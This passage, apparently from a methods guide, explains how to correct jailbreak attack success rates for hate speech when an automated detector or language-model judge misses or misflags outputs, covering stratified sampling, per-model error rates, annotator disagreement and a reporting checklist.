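People who read only the flagged outputs can measure the detector's precision but not its recall. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, which removes false alarms but leaves out every success that the judge missed. In the worked example, precision was 20/58, or 0.34, so this method would reduce the rate from 12.0 to 4.1 per cent, when the missed successes add about another percentage point. The omission would be larger for a model that writes mostly implicit hate.

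A simple random sample includes unflagged outputs, but it may contain few hateful ones. Researchers can instead sample flagged and unflagged outputs separately and weight each result by that group's share of all outputs. Suppose people read 250 of each and find hate in 86 of the flagged outputs and 3 of the unflagged ones. The estimate is 0.12 × 86/250 + 0.88 × 3/250, or 5.2 per cent, with a margin of about 1.4 points. This margin is smaller than the margin from PPI++ with 500 labels in the earlier example.

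Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the three missed texts, because each unflagged text in the sample represents far more outputs than a flagged one. Even if people had found no misses, the true share of hate speech among unflagged outputs could be as high as 1.2 per cent, which would add about one percentage point to the overall rate. A researcher who reads 50 unflagged outputs and finds no hate speech has therefore learned very little about how much the classifier misses.

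### Labels for each model and attack

A pooled sample isn't enough to measure a classifier's error, because the error rate can differ greatly between the models being judged. Becker and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's labels with a person's for 100 outputs from each of nine models. The two disagreed on 12 per cent of outputs overall, but that average would be wrong for nearly all of the models. There were no disagreements for GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20b, while the rate was 1 per cent for GPT-3.5, 22 per cent for Dolly2 and 36 per cent for OPT.

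The type of error also differed. For GPT-4, every disagreement was about a refusal that the judge had labelled as a harmless answer. These errors don't change the number of hateful outputs, but they change the rate if the study leaves out refusals. The false alarms on OPT's text do raise the number of hateful outputs.

A study of three models under two attacks has six combinations. Labelling 500 outputs for each would mean reading 3,000 outputs, which takes about 25 hours at half a minute per output. That is a lot of work for a small team, though far less than labelling everything. Fiedler suggests estimating J for each model first and sharing labels between models only if the values are close. But he warns that similar values don't prove that sharing is safe. One detector could have a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one model and the reverse on another, which gives a J of 0.6 for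 both.

Reusing old labels for new outputs requires an assumption about what has stayed the same. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) estimated the share of toxic comments on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube every week for a year, using one labelled sample per platform. It compared the assumption that a given score always means the same probability of toxicity with the assumption that toxic and harmless comments each keep the same distribution of scores.

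The probability that a text with a given score is hateful depends on how common hate is, so the first assumption fails if safety training makes hate rarer. The second could still hold if the model's style hasn't changed. A new jailbreak that makes the model swear would violate both assumptions, so its outputs would need new labels.

### Disagreement between annotators

Lee and colleagues treat the human label as the truth and assume that people either agree or have a fixed way to settle disagreements. Hate speech doesn't fit this assumption well. Shen and colleagues' annotators agreed much less about OPT's outputs than about GPT-4's, so a correction for OPT would use less reliable labels.

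The misclassification formula also applies to human annotators' errors. If annotators catch all the hate but wrongly label 1 per cent of harmless outputs as hateful, they will measure a true rate of 2 per cent as about 3 per cent. No correction based on their labels can remove this error, and the intervals in the table above do not account for it.

Researchers should keep each annotator's labels, not just the majority vote. Suppose one annotator finds hate in 18 of 500 outputs (3.6 per cent) and another in 34 (6.8 per cent). The choice of annotator then affects the result about as much as sampling error does. Publishing both rates shows readers that the result depends on what each annotator counts as hate.

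### What a study should report

Fiedler proposes a checklist for studies that use language-model judges, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and jailbreak. Adapted to hate speech, their advice and the examples above lead to this list:

- The definition of hate speech, the detector's version and threshold, the date of scoring, and the treatment of refusals.
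- The flagged rate and the corrected rate, with the name of the correction method.
- The number of outputs in each cell of the table of human labels against detector verdicts, separately for every model and attack. Readers can then recalculate recall, specificity and J themselves.
- How the researchers chose the labelled outputs, including how many were unflagged, and the weights if they sampled flagged and unflagged outputs separately.
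- A confidence interval that covers both the scored outputs and the labelled sample. If there are several outputs per prompt, the calculation should resample whole prompts, because outputs to the same prompt tend to be alike. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does the equivalent for peer reviews, resampling whole papers and redrawing the judge's error rates each time.
- For comparisons, the difference in J between the models or attacks, with its own interval, and a reason for any sharing of labels between them.
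- The number of annotators, their instructions, their agreement for each model, and the rate according to each annotator.
- A weaker claim if J is low or differs clearly between models. Fiedler specifically warns against trying several corrections and publishing the one with the most favourable result.
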